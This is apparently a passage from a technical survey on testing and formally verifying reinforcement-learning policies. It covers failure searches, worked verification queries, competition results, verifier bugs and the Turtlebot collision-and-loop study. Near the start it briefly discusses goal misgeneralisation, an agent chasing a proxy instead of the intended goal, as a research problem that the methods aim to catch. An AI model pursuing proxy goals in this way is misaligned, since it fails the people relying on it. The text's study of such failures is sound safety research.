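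The experimenters also tested methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and what the agent achieves. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods train it on more such levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all of the methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese. When the experimenters supplied the exact best return for each level, the most flexible method succeeded in all three environments, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But when that method had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than standard training did in the environment with keys and chests.

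A second theorem states that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mix of the levels. This rules out goal misgeneralisation within the set of levels the designer defined, provided the reward is correct even in the rare ones. In practice, the training methods did not always find such a policy.

### Searching for failures

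A tester can also search for cases where a finished policy fails, and Uesato and colleagues used the training record to do this. Earlier versions of an agent fail more often than the final one, so their failures provide enough examples to train a second network to predict which starting conditions are likely to lead to failure. The search draws 1,000 random starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. It repeats this until the agent fails.

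The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents for each task.

| Task | Random testing | Search | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Random testing took about 77 hours to find a failure in the humanoid agent. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. When Uesato and colleagues compared the 50 versions of the agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so it could not be used to choose among those 36. Testing the difficult cases quickly exposed the weak versions and led to a choice that was over three times as reliable.

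A search that favours difficult cases exaggerates the failure rate, but the tester can correct for this by weighting failures. If a case comes up ten times as often in the search as in random testing, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. With this weighting, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

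The method in *DreamTest* gets more information from the training log by training a network to predict, step by step, what the agent will observe and do from a given start, and whether the episode will end in failure. The tester can then try thousands of starts in imagined episodes and run in the simulator only the starts predicted most likely to lead to failure.

Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs. Their best searches found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. Random testing found 0.5 in parking, at most four with the humanoid and fewer than one in driving. The comparison leaves out the time spent training the predictors, which was 20 minutes to an hour for each of the ten networks in the best searches.

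These counts may overstate how many separate problems the searches found, because a failure counted as new if its starting conditions, rounded to four decimal places, differed from those of every logged failure. One driving search made slight changes to logged failures. It found an average of 36.8 failures, of which 33.0 were exact repeats, and nearly all the rest showed the same behaviour. The search that found 12.2 new failures sampled new tracks instead, and its failures fell into about five groups.

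*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that low reward is a poor guide to where a well-trained agent will fail, because such an agent gets high reward almost everywhere. The paper's method instead tests cases that people would expect to be difficult, and uses less than half the resources of random testing.

Searches that learn from the training log work best when the final agent fails in the same ways as earlier versions. If it has developed a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the dangerous cases as safe, and the tester may never try them. A search that finds no failures also doesn't justify the $3/n$ bound, because the tester did not choose the cases at random. The weighted estimate doesn't fully solve this problem. Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor underestimates the probability of some failures, the estimate will often be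 too low unless the tester runs a very large number of episodes.

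## How a trained network is formally verified

A trained network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can cover a whole range of inputs at once by calculating bounds on the output. As in the Turtlebot checks, a query combines the network, bounds on its inputs and the negation of the desired property. The verifier looks for an input within those bounds that violates the property, or for a proof that none exists.

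### A query worked by hand

Suppose a robot has one sensor, which gives the distance $x$ in metres to the nearest obstacle ahead. Turning always scores 0, and moving forward scores

$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(x-0.1)-\text{ReLU}(x),$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The Turtlebot's network also consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, but has 32 of them instead of two. The robot moves forward only if $g(x)$ is positive, and the designer wants it never to do so within 0.3 metres of an obstacle. The query therefore asks for an $x$ between 0 and 0.3 with $g(x)>0$.

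The simplest method calculates an interval for each part of the formula. Since $x-0.1$ lies between −0.1 and 0.2, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The second lies between 0 and 0.3. Their difference therefore lies between $0-0.3=-0.3$ and $0.2-0=0.2$. These bounds are inconclusive because they allow positive scores without showing that any occur. The upper bound is too high because it combines the first term at $x=0.3$ with the second term at $x=0$, and $x$ cannot have both values at once.

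Splitting the range at $x=0.1$, where the first ReLU switches on, gives two easy cases:

- If $x$ is between 0 and 0.1, the first ReLU is 0, so $g(x)=-x$, which is never positive.
- If $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, both ReLUs simply pass on their inputs, so $g(x)=(x-0.1)-x=-0.1$.

The two cases cover the whole range, so no counterexample exists and the verifier reports UNSAT. If the designer had required every score to be below −0.05, the verifier would have reported SAT with a counterexample such as $x=0.02$, where the score is −0.02. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it once.

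### Bounds, branches and their cost

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. Between $x=0$ and $x=0.3$, the first ReLU rises from 0 to 0.2 and never goes above the straight line joining those two points, which is $\tfrac23x$. The second ReLU is just $x$. Therefore

$$g(x)\le\tfrac23x-x=-\tfrac13x\le 0,$$

which proves the property in one step. The intervals failed because they discarded the connection between the two terms, whereas the line keeps it.

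Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning tool, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, passes linear bounds of this kind through a network layer by layer. In a large network the slack in each bound accumulates, and the final bounds may again be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem, either by dividing an input's range or by treating the two cases of one ReLU separately. It calculates new bounds for each branch, drops the branches where the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. This procedure is called branch and bound.

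Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. The Turtlebot's 32 ReLUs allow up to $2^{32}$ combinations, about 4.3 billion, and a network with 300 allows up to about $2\times10^{90}$. A verifier rarely has to examine them all, because many ReLUs stay on or stay off over the whole input range and a good bound can eliminate millions of combinations at once. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

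Verification is NP-complete, as Corsi and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known, such as deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

A small network can represent such a formula. Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. The expression $1-\text{ReLU}(b-a)$ equals 0 if $a$ is false and $b$ is true, and 1 otherwise, so it represents "$a$ or not $b$". To rule out values between 0 and 1, the query also requires $\text{ReLU}(a)-\text{ReLU}(2a-1)$ to be at most zero. The network can then make every clause equal 1 exactly when the formula can be true. With 100 variables, there are $2^{100}$ combinations. The competition includes 100 queries built in a similar way, half with a solution and half without.

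### From one decision to a whole run

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise checks of a single decision from multi-step checks of a run. A step-wise check needs only the network, while a multi-step check also needs a model of the environment that gives the possible starting states and the states that can follow each action.

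Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at distance $d$, and its policy moves it forward by $\text{ReLU}(d-1)/2$ metres at each step. The model is then

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(d_t-1),$$

and the robot starts between 2 and 3 metres away.

Unrolling checks the first $k$ steps by linking $k$ copies of the network, with each copy's action determining the next copy's input. After one step the robot is between 1.5 and 2 metres from the wall, and after two steps it is between 1.25 and 1.5 metres away, so it can't hit the wall within two steps. Unrolling can find a violation within $k$ steps but cannot rule out a later one. Each added copy also makes the problem larger. Two copies are enough for the Turtlebot's left-right loop, but ten steps would mean 320 ReLUs.

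An inductive invariant proves safety for runs of any length. It is a set of states that includes every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no transition leading out of it. For this robot, one such set is all the states with $d\ge1$. If $d\ge1$, the next distance, $(d+1)/2$, is also at least 1, so the robot never reaches the wall.

The verifier has to consider only one step to check that the system cannot leave the set. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) reports doing this in seconds for networks with two layers of 1,024 units, whether or not the environment responded unpredictably. However, somebody has to propose a suitable set. If the robot had momentum, the set of all states in which it has not hit the wall would not work, because it would include a robot that is 0.1 metres away, moving at full speed and about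 to hit the wall. The set must exclude such states, as the viability kernel does.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) used $k$-induction to reduce the need for a carefully chosen set. The verifier checks the first $k$ steps by unrolling, then looks for any sequence of $k$ safe states followed by an unsafe one, wherever the sequence starts. If there is none, the system is always safe. If there is one, it may start in a state that the system can never reach, so the result is inconclusive and the verifier tries a larger $k$.

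Their tool, whiRL 2.0, also uses this idea for liveness properties. One of its test cases was Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. If conditions stay excellent, Aurora should eventually raise its sending rate. The verifier looks for $k$ consecutive decisions under excellent conditions that never raise the rate. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every $k$ consecutive decisions under these conditions. If one exists, Aurora might still raise its rate later.

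A ranking function is another way to prove that something eventually happens. It assigns each state a number that cannot fall forever but must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. The robot's distance $d$ from the wall, in metres, can serve as this number. While $d$ is more than 1.1, each step reduces it by $(d-1)/2$, which is more than 0.05, so a robot that starts at most 3 metres away must come within 1.1 metres in at most $1.9/0.05=38$ steps.

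The robot can't loop on the way, because returning to an earlier state would restore the earlier distance. The proof also needs a minimum fall, because this robot's distance keeps falling forever without reaching 1 metre. Proving only that the distance falls would not show that the robot gets there.

The Turtlebot's progress reward also favours a falling distance, but training only increases the reward on average, while a ranking function has to fall at every step. Distance often doesn't, because a robot may need to move away from its target to get round an obstacle. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another, where the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the target did not always fall. The paper therefore uses $k$-induction to check a weaker property, that the spacecraft eventually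 starts moving towards the target.

Even properties chosen for $k$-induction can be hard to prove. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports counterexamples to properties such as decreasing distance when the spacecraft was close to the target along one axis and needed elaborate manoeuvres to dock. Often the spacecraft could still dock, and only the chosen property failed to hold over a few steps.

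### Random policies and environments

If a policy picks its actions at random, almost any run may be possible, and a proof that failure is impossible may be out of reach. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely failure is. Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 in a failure state, and $p_0(s)=0$ in every other state. Otherwise,

$$p_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s'),$$

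where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. This probability can include both the policy's random choices and random events such as a slipping wheel.

Suppose a robot works on a loading dock. In each step that begins at the edge, it falls off with probability 0.02, stays at the edge with probability 0.48 and moves to the middle with probability 0.5. From the middle, it returns to the edge with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. If the robot starts at the edge, its chance of falling is 2% within one step and $0.02+0.48\times0.02=2.96\%$ within two. If it starts in the middle, its chance of falling within two steps is $0.1\times0.02=0.2\%$. Its chance of falling within three steps from the edge is therefore $0.02+0.48\times0.0296+0.5\times0.002$, or about 3.5%.

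A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so a model checker can't list them all. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into regions and calculate bounds on how likely the network is to choose each action anywhere in a region. If the chance of a fatal action ranges from 1% to 4% within one region, the calculation uses 4%. They prove that the result is an upper bound on the probability of failure within $k$ steps. This bound may be far above the true probability when the regions are too large, in which case their method splits the regions and calculates again.

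The resulting bound applies to the worst starting state, whereas a bound from random tests applies to an average over starting states and has a 5% chance of error from sampling. However, Bacci and Parker need a model of the environment that predicts the effect of each action. In their experiments, only the policy is random, although they say other kinds of randomness would be easy to add.

### What verifiers can handle

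The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best public measure of what verifiers can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

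| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | Certify the safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
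| VGG16 | Classify large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The tools have improved a lot since the original ACAS Xu checks, which took from seconds to days and in some cases never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the transformers, but some of its queries allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformer queries allow small changes to every pixel, and the attention layers also contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

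The overall share of 94% also depends on which queries the organisers included. On a benchmark of image classifiers designed to be challenging, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN solved 38 of 60 queries. But the benchmark's designer had chosen 18 of the 60 from queries that the same tool had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Only 5% of the 60,000 queries he drew from had timed out.

For reinforcement-learning policies, Marzari and colleagues find that step-wise checks are the most mature, while multi-step checks have no standard benchmarks and usually assume the effects of actions are known. The Turtlebot's network has fewer than 500 parameters, but a property covering several of its decisions can still be hard to check. This may be why Corsi and colleagues' check on large turns so often timed out.

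A designer may also want to know every input on which a policy fails, which is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report that, for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. An approximate method took 12.8 seconds to map 91% of it, and one based on sampling took 0.3 seconds to map about the same share with an error of 0.06%. The sampling method gives up certainty for speed, so its map can help a designer find problems but doesn't prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

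Verifying policies with memory remains an open problem. Their actions depend on an internal state built from everything they have observed, and it is hard to determine which internal states can occur. If the verifier includes states that cannot occur, it returns counterexamples that no sequence of observations could produce.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94.

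The winner had one, on a benchmark its own team had designed to catch unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

Having no recorded errors in the competition does not prove that a verifier is correct. If the right answer is unknown and one tool claims a proof, the organisers count it as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries and received full marks, while the overall winner managed 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong.

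Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds each result. In the hand-worked example, $g(0)$ is exactly 0. In a larger network with the same zero margin, a tiny rounding error could make a score positive even though the proof is correct. In the competition, a tool receives full marks for a counterexample that satisfies the output condition only to within 0.0001, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. A designer can guard against rounding by requiring a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error.

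Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that an independent program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition currently requires no comparable evidence when a verifier claims that no counterexample exists.

### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to verification is that a proof holds only for the stated property, input bounds and model of the environment. Even with a perfect verifier, the designer can get any of these wrong, just as they can get a penalty wrong.

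The robot in the hand-worked example has a serious fault that the query missed. Its score for moving forward is −0.1 at every distance above 0.1 metres, so it never moves forward, even when nothing is in its way. The proof was correct, but the designer had specified only that the robot must not drive into things. A second query for a distance between 0.5 and 1 metre at which the robot does not move forward would find a counterexample immediately.

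The input bounds can also leave out dangerous cases. Suppose the beam of a robot's laser sensor passes through glass. A proof that the robot never moves forward when the sensor reads less than 0.3 metres doesn't cover glass walls, because the sensor reads a much larger distance there.

The bounds are hard even to state for images, because nobody can list every combination of pixel values that shows a pedestrian. Amir, Schapira and Katz chose to verify network controllers such as Aurora partly because each input to these controllers has a clear meaning.

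One competition benchmark deals with this by placing an image-generating network in front of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from the allowed inputs, but it does not cover a snowy taxiway if the generator never produces one.

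The model of the environment may also be wrong. The robot driving towards the wall provably never hits it if it moves exactly as far as the policy commands. But if the floor is so slippery that the robot moves three times as far, then starting 3 metres away with a command to move 1 metre, it would hit the wall in its first step.

Unlike a penalty, however, a proof has explicit assumptions, which the designer can examine and often relax. Suppose the robot travels $s$ times as far as commanded. If it is $1+e$ metres from the wall, the next step changes $e$ to $e(1-s/2)$. This is never negative if $s$ is at most 2, so the robot stays at least 1 metre from the wall even on a floor so slippery that it travels twice as far as commanded. Training the robot with penalties on slippery floors might make it just as safe, but would not establish how much sliding is safe.

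A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that never occurred in training. A gap in the property being verified also does less harm than the same gap in a penalty, because a property checked only after training has no effect on the network's weights. This advantage shrinks if the designer keeps retraining and selecting policies until one passes.

When a property fails, the designer can replay the counterexample in a simulator or on the real robot. If the robot misbehaves, the policy needs fixing. If the counterexample is impossible, such as a set of sensor readings that no room could produce, the input bounds are too wide.

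Bounds that are too narrow are harder to notice, because they lead to a proof instead of a counterexample. For example, a designer might require a distance to be both above 0.3 and below 0.2. No input meets both conditions, so the verifier would report any property as proved. The designer can catch this mistake by removing the negated property from the query and checking whether the verifier can find any input that satisfies the bounds. To find bounds that leave out only some real situations, the designer can record the robot's sensor readings in use and check whether they fall inside the bounds.

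## Checking 780 trained robot controllers for collisions and loops

The Turtlebot study provides the most direct evidence on whether penalising a behaviour in training keeps it out of the finished policy. Amir and colleagues trained 780 controllers that lost reward for every collision. They then used a verifier, which found that 752 of the controllers would drive into an obstacle in at least one situation where they had room to turn away.

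### The controllers

All the controllers used the Turtlebot network, which has nine inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and three actions. The forward action moves the robot 5 cm. Earlier work on this robot used layers of 64 units and five actions. Amir and colleagues chose a smaller network because it was about as successful and quicker to verify.

The experimenters used three algorithms to train the controllers, all with the Turtlebot reward (three times the progress, minus 0.001 per step, plus 1 at the target or minus 1 for a collision). DDQN learns to estimate the long-run value of each action. Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, and PPO does the same but limits how far one update can change them. The experimenters ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds and saved five controllers per seed after different amounts of training, which gave 260 controllers per algorithm.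 They saved only controllers that had succeeded in at least 96% of training runs.

The collision penalty was large enough to make an avoidable collision a bad choice. If the reward measures distance in metres, a 5 cm step straight towards the target earns about 0.15, while a collision loses 1. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, even turning on the spot forever loses a total of only 0.1. An optimal policy would turn away whenever it had room, so a controller that drives on instead has not learned the optimal behaviour.

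### Turning collisions and loops into queries

A collision query concerns a single decision. For an obstacle straight ahead, the verifier, a program called Marabou, searched for inputs that met all of these conditions:

| Quantity | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Front sensor | 0.135 to 0.185 metres |
| Other six sensors | 0.2 to 1 metre |
| Angle to the target | Any |
| Distance to the target | At least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
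| Network's output | "Forward" scores higher than both turns |

The sensor sits at the centre of the robot, so the robot's body keeps every reading above 0.135 metres. The upper limit of 0.185 metres is one 5 cm step further. The other readings guarantee that the robot has room to turn. Two more queries place the obstacle 30° to the left or right of straight ahead, still close enough for the robot to hit it by moving forward.

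Loops involve several decisions, so the query has to link the readings at each step to those at the next. Otherwise, the verifier could consider cases where a wall vanishes between two steps. But the robot has no map from which the verifier could work out the next readings.

Amir and colleagues solved this by spacing the sensors 30° apart, the same angle as a turn. Suppose the seven sensors, from left to right, read 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 metres. After a right turn, each sensor points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. The readings become 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 and one new number. If $l_1,\dots,l_7$ are the old readings and $l'_1,\dots,l'_7$ the new ones, then

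$$l'_i=l_{i+1}\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,6.$$

The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by one twelfth of a full circle.

To find a left-right loop, the verifier searches for readings on which the network turns the robot right and then, once the turn has shifted those readings, turns it left. Two steps are enough because the second turn restores the robot's original nine inputs. The query contains two copies of the network, with 18 inputs in total, but the constraints linking the copies fix eight of them, leaving ten free.

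A full turn takes twelve steps of 30°. The query for it links twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total, and checks whether all twelve can output the same turn. Left and right turns have one query each.

Together, these patterns include every way of looping on the spot. While the robot only turns, its input depends only on its heading. If it switches turning direction, it returns to the heading it has just left and must make the same choice as before, which produces the left-right loop. Otherwise, it keeps making full turns. The loop queries also require every sensor to read at least 0.2 metres, which leaves room for any action, so no obstacle forces the robot to keep turning.

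### A margin that weakens the proofs

A deterministic controller takes the action with the highest score, however small the lead. Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the bad action led by a set margin, which was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. To compare the algorithms fairly despite their different score scales, they sampled about 4,000 decisions per algorithm from ordinary episodes and set the margin so that the winning action's lead was below it in 75% of those decisions. For the loop queries, they divided the margin by the number of steps.

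A PPO controller therefore passes the collision check even if its output for driving into a wall leads the outputs for the other actions by 4. The counterexamples are still genuine, since the network does select the bad action on those inputs. But a proof in this study means only that no violation exceeds the margin, so more than 752 controllers may be able to collide.

### What the verifier found

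The experimenters ran six queries on each of the 780 controllers, or 4,680 in all. Each cell below covers 260 controllers and gives the number with a violation, followed by the number the verifier proved had none. Where the two add up to less than 260, the verifier returned no result for the rest.

| Property violated | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 / 12 | 254 / 6 | 197 / 63 |
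| Collision ahead and to the left | 259 / 1 | 255 / 5 | 196 / 64 |
| Collision ahead and to the right | 258 / 2 | 252 / 8 | 207 / 53 |
| Left-right loop | 260 / 0 | 145 / 115 | 214 / 45 |
| Endless left turns | 56 / 77 | 5 / 185 | 26 / 198 |
| Endless right turns | 56 / 61 | 120 / 97 | 30 / 198 |

All 260 DDQN controllers had at least one possible collision, as did 256 of the Reinforce controllers and 236 of the PPO controllers. The other 28 had no possible collisions, but 26 of them could loop. Only two of the 780 controllers passed all six checks, both trained with PPO.

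PPO did best on collisions but not on every property. Its controllers were more likely than Reinforce's to have a left-right loop (82% against 56%). Reinforce's full-turn violations were strongly biased to the right (120 of 125). Success rates in training did not reveal these differences.

The collision queries usually took seconds and the left-right loop queries usually took minutes, but the twelve-step queries for full turns usually ran for hours. About 29% of the full-turn queries reached the 12-hour limit. No other queries did, so 9.6% of all queries timed out.

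The timeouts make the figures for full turns uncertain. Amir and colleagues report violations in 44.8% of DDQN queries, 30.7% of Reinforce queries and 12.4% of PPO queries, but these percentages exclude queries without a verdict, which made up more than half of the DDQN total. The share of all DDQN queries with a violation could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the unresolved queries had one, to 73%, if all of them did.

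### Properties lost with more training

The five controllers from each seed differed only in how long they had trained, so the experimenters could check whether a controller kept a good property as training continued. They counted the cases in which one controller provably avoided endless turns in a given direction and a later one from the same seed did not. Across 52 seeds and two directions, they found 21 such losses for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

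Amir and colleagues had expected PPO to be the most stable because it restricts each update. The many timeouts may also have hidden some losses, especially for DDQN.

### Comparison with a faster search

The experimenters also tried a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most favours the bad action. The attack is much faster than verification, but it can't prove that no violation exists. They ran it on the three collision properties with the same margins.

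| Algorithm | Violations found by the gradient attack | Violations found by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 |
| PPO | 345 | 600 |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 |

The attack missed a third of the violations overall and nearly half of those in DDQN controllers. A designer who relied on it would have cleared many controllers that could collide. Each attack started only from the centre of the allowed range and took 40 small steps. Starting from more points would probably have found some of the violations it missed.

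### Choosing between the two survivors

The two controllers that passed every check behaved quite differently. Amir and colleagues used the verifier to find how much clear space each one needed before it would move forward, repeating the query with an obstacle at different distances straight ahead until they knew the answer to within a centimetre. One controller could move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres away, while the other never did with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres.

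The cautious controller may take long detours and may fail to reach a target close to a wall. None of the six properties rules this out, since they cover only collisions and turning on the spot. The designer needed another query to find the fault.

### From counterexamples to real rooms

A counterexample shows that a violation is possible but not how often it happens. The robot might meet that combination of readings once in a million trips, or in every narrow corridor. The 96% success rate doesn't show which, because it allows up to one failure in every 25 training runs.

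Some of the sensor readings may never occur in a real room. The collision queries allow almost any combination of distances on the other six sensors, with a target in any direction. This includes a thin post just in front of the robot, with open space on both sides and the target right behind it. Amir and colleagues justify this by noting that a robot without a map could meet any arrangement of obstacles. In a similar navigation example, Marzari and colleagues use a narrower query that allows only small changes around one specific situation, to represent sensor noise. This avoids most impossible readings, but a proof then covers far fewer situations.

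The researchers tested some of the results on a physical Turtlebot. They report that controllers the verifier had flagged did misbehave, and they published a video of some of the failures. The problem therefore isn't confined to artificial inputs. But they don't say in the paper how many counterexamples they reproduced, so the share that could occur in practice is unknown.

Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose actions partly at random, but the experimenters removed this randomness before verification. With the randomness, a robot would eventually leave a left-right loop by chance, so training may have done little to discourage the loop. Removing it can expose loops that were less visible during training, as in the MiniGrid experiments. This doesn't explain the loop results for DDQN, whose controllers are meant to take the action with the highest score.

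The queries also don't cover loops in which the robot moves. For example, the robot could move forward, make six left turns, move forward again and make six more left turns. It would then be back at its starting position and heading, and could repeat the same 14 actions. No query in the study would find this loop, because the robot never makes twelve turns in a row.

It is also unclear how much the collision penalty helped, because every controller was trained with it. Controllers trained without it might have done far worse. Loops had no specific penalty and were discouraged only by the 0.001 deducted at every step. Measuring the effect of a targeted penalty requires comparing controllers trained with and without it.

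### A penalty for raising the rate too often

Members of the same research group made such comparisons in two other papers. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) worked with Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data. They wanted to stop it from taking more than its share of a connection by repeatedly raising its rate.

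The rule is written as a scenario, a short program that runs alongside training and monitors the agent's actions. After two rate increases in a row, the scenario blocks a third until the agent lowers the rate or keeps it steady. The agent can still choose the blocked action, but it receives a penalty of 4.5 instead of that step's normal reward.

Without the penalty, Aurora broke the rule 35 to 45 times in each 400-step training episode, or on about 9% to 11% of steps. The penalty reduced this rate to about 0.34%. Both agents reached a similar reward, but the penalised one took about 40,000 rounds of training instead of 3,000.

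Yerushalmi and colleagues chose the penalty size by trial and error. Penalties below 2 were too small to make the agent follow the rule, and penalties of 10 or more made it harder for the agent to learn the main task.

The reduction is large, but 0.34% of 400 steps is still more than one violation per episode. The counts also come from training, while the policy was still changing, and the experimenters did not run a verifier on the trained policy. Since the rule concerns only three consecutive decisions, a verification query with three linked copies of the network might have been feasible.

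### Penalised motions that a verifier then checked

Corsi and colleagues' 2022 paper includes both a comparison group and formal verification. They again used the Turtlebot, this time with networks of 32 units in each hidden layer, and used scenarios to discourage three motions: reversed turns, turns of more than 180°, and turning when the target was straight ahead and the path was clear.

Instead of fixing the penalties by hand, they let training adjust a separate weight for each rule. If $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_k$ the expected number of violations of rule $k$, training tried to maximise

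$$\alpha J_R-\sum_k\lambda_k J_k,\qquad \alpha+\sum_k\lambda_k=1,\qquad \sum_k\lambda_k\le\tfrac12.$$

The weights on the rules started at zero and began to change only once the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes, which gave it time to learn the task first. Because $\alpha$ never falls below one half, the weights on all the rules together never exceed the weight on the reward. The penalty for breaking one rule once is therefore at most 1 in units of the original reward, the same as the penalty for a collision.

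Like reversals, the other two motions became rare during training, falling from about 3 and 17 per episode to almost none. For verification, the experimenters selected 60 policies from each group, each with a success rate above 85%.

| Rule | Without the rules: can break it | With the rules: can break it | With the rules: proved to follow it | With the rules: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversed turns | 60 of 60 | 22 | 38 | 0 |
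| No turns above 180° | 51 of 60 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 of 60 | 9 | 34 | 17 |

The verifier did not prove any of the three properties for any policy trained without the rules, though it reached no verdict on nine of those policies for turns above 180°. The penalties used in training therefore produced many policies that provably follow a rule on every input the query covers, which is a much stronger result than an improvement in average behaviour.

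However, nobody could tell from the training record which policies these were. For turns above 180°, the verifier found no violations, but it timed out 19 times, so it is not known whether every policy follows the rule. At most 34 of the 60 policies were proven to follow all three rules. The exact number is unclear because the paper gives results for each rule separately.

Corsi and colleagues also compared their method with the fixed penalties from the Aurora experiment and report fewer violations with their adjustable weights. They used a fixed penalty of 1.0 when comparing success rates and 0.05 when comparing reversals, so a better fixed penalty might have narrowed the gap. A standard Lagrangian method also reduced violations, but its policies did not reach a high success rate.

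### Later work on similar robots

No one appears to have directly replicated the study of 780 controllers. Later papers report related failures and apply similar checks to other robots, but none repeats the comparison at that scale.

*ROVER* (2025) also uses a Turtlebot3, with 24 distance readings and five turning speeds. The robot's forward speed is constant, so it can't turn on the spot. The reward penalised the controller for getting close to obstacles and for failing an episode, but it still behaved unsafely after 500 training episodes. This is weak evidence about penalties, because the paper describes the controller as under-trained.

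Turning on the spot also remains a problem. *Sight Over Site* (2025) trains a robot to find a good position for inspecting an object, and during training the agent often rotated in place until its time ran out.

One-step checks have proved easy to adapt. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) describes a query for a boat near a coastline, which asks whether the network ever steers left towards the shore. In their 2024 paper, Corsi and colleagues checked a robot that can vary its speed. The query for an obstacle ahead looks for inputs on which

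$$x_{\text{front}}-0.17<0.015\,y,$$

where $x_{\text{front}}$ is the front reading and $y$ the network's output for forward speed. The robot would then move further than the free space in front of it allows. Further queries cover obstacles to either side. Corsi and colleagues write that they can't guarantee the robot's absolute safety in such a complex task, only that it obeys the constraints on their list.

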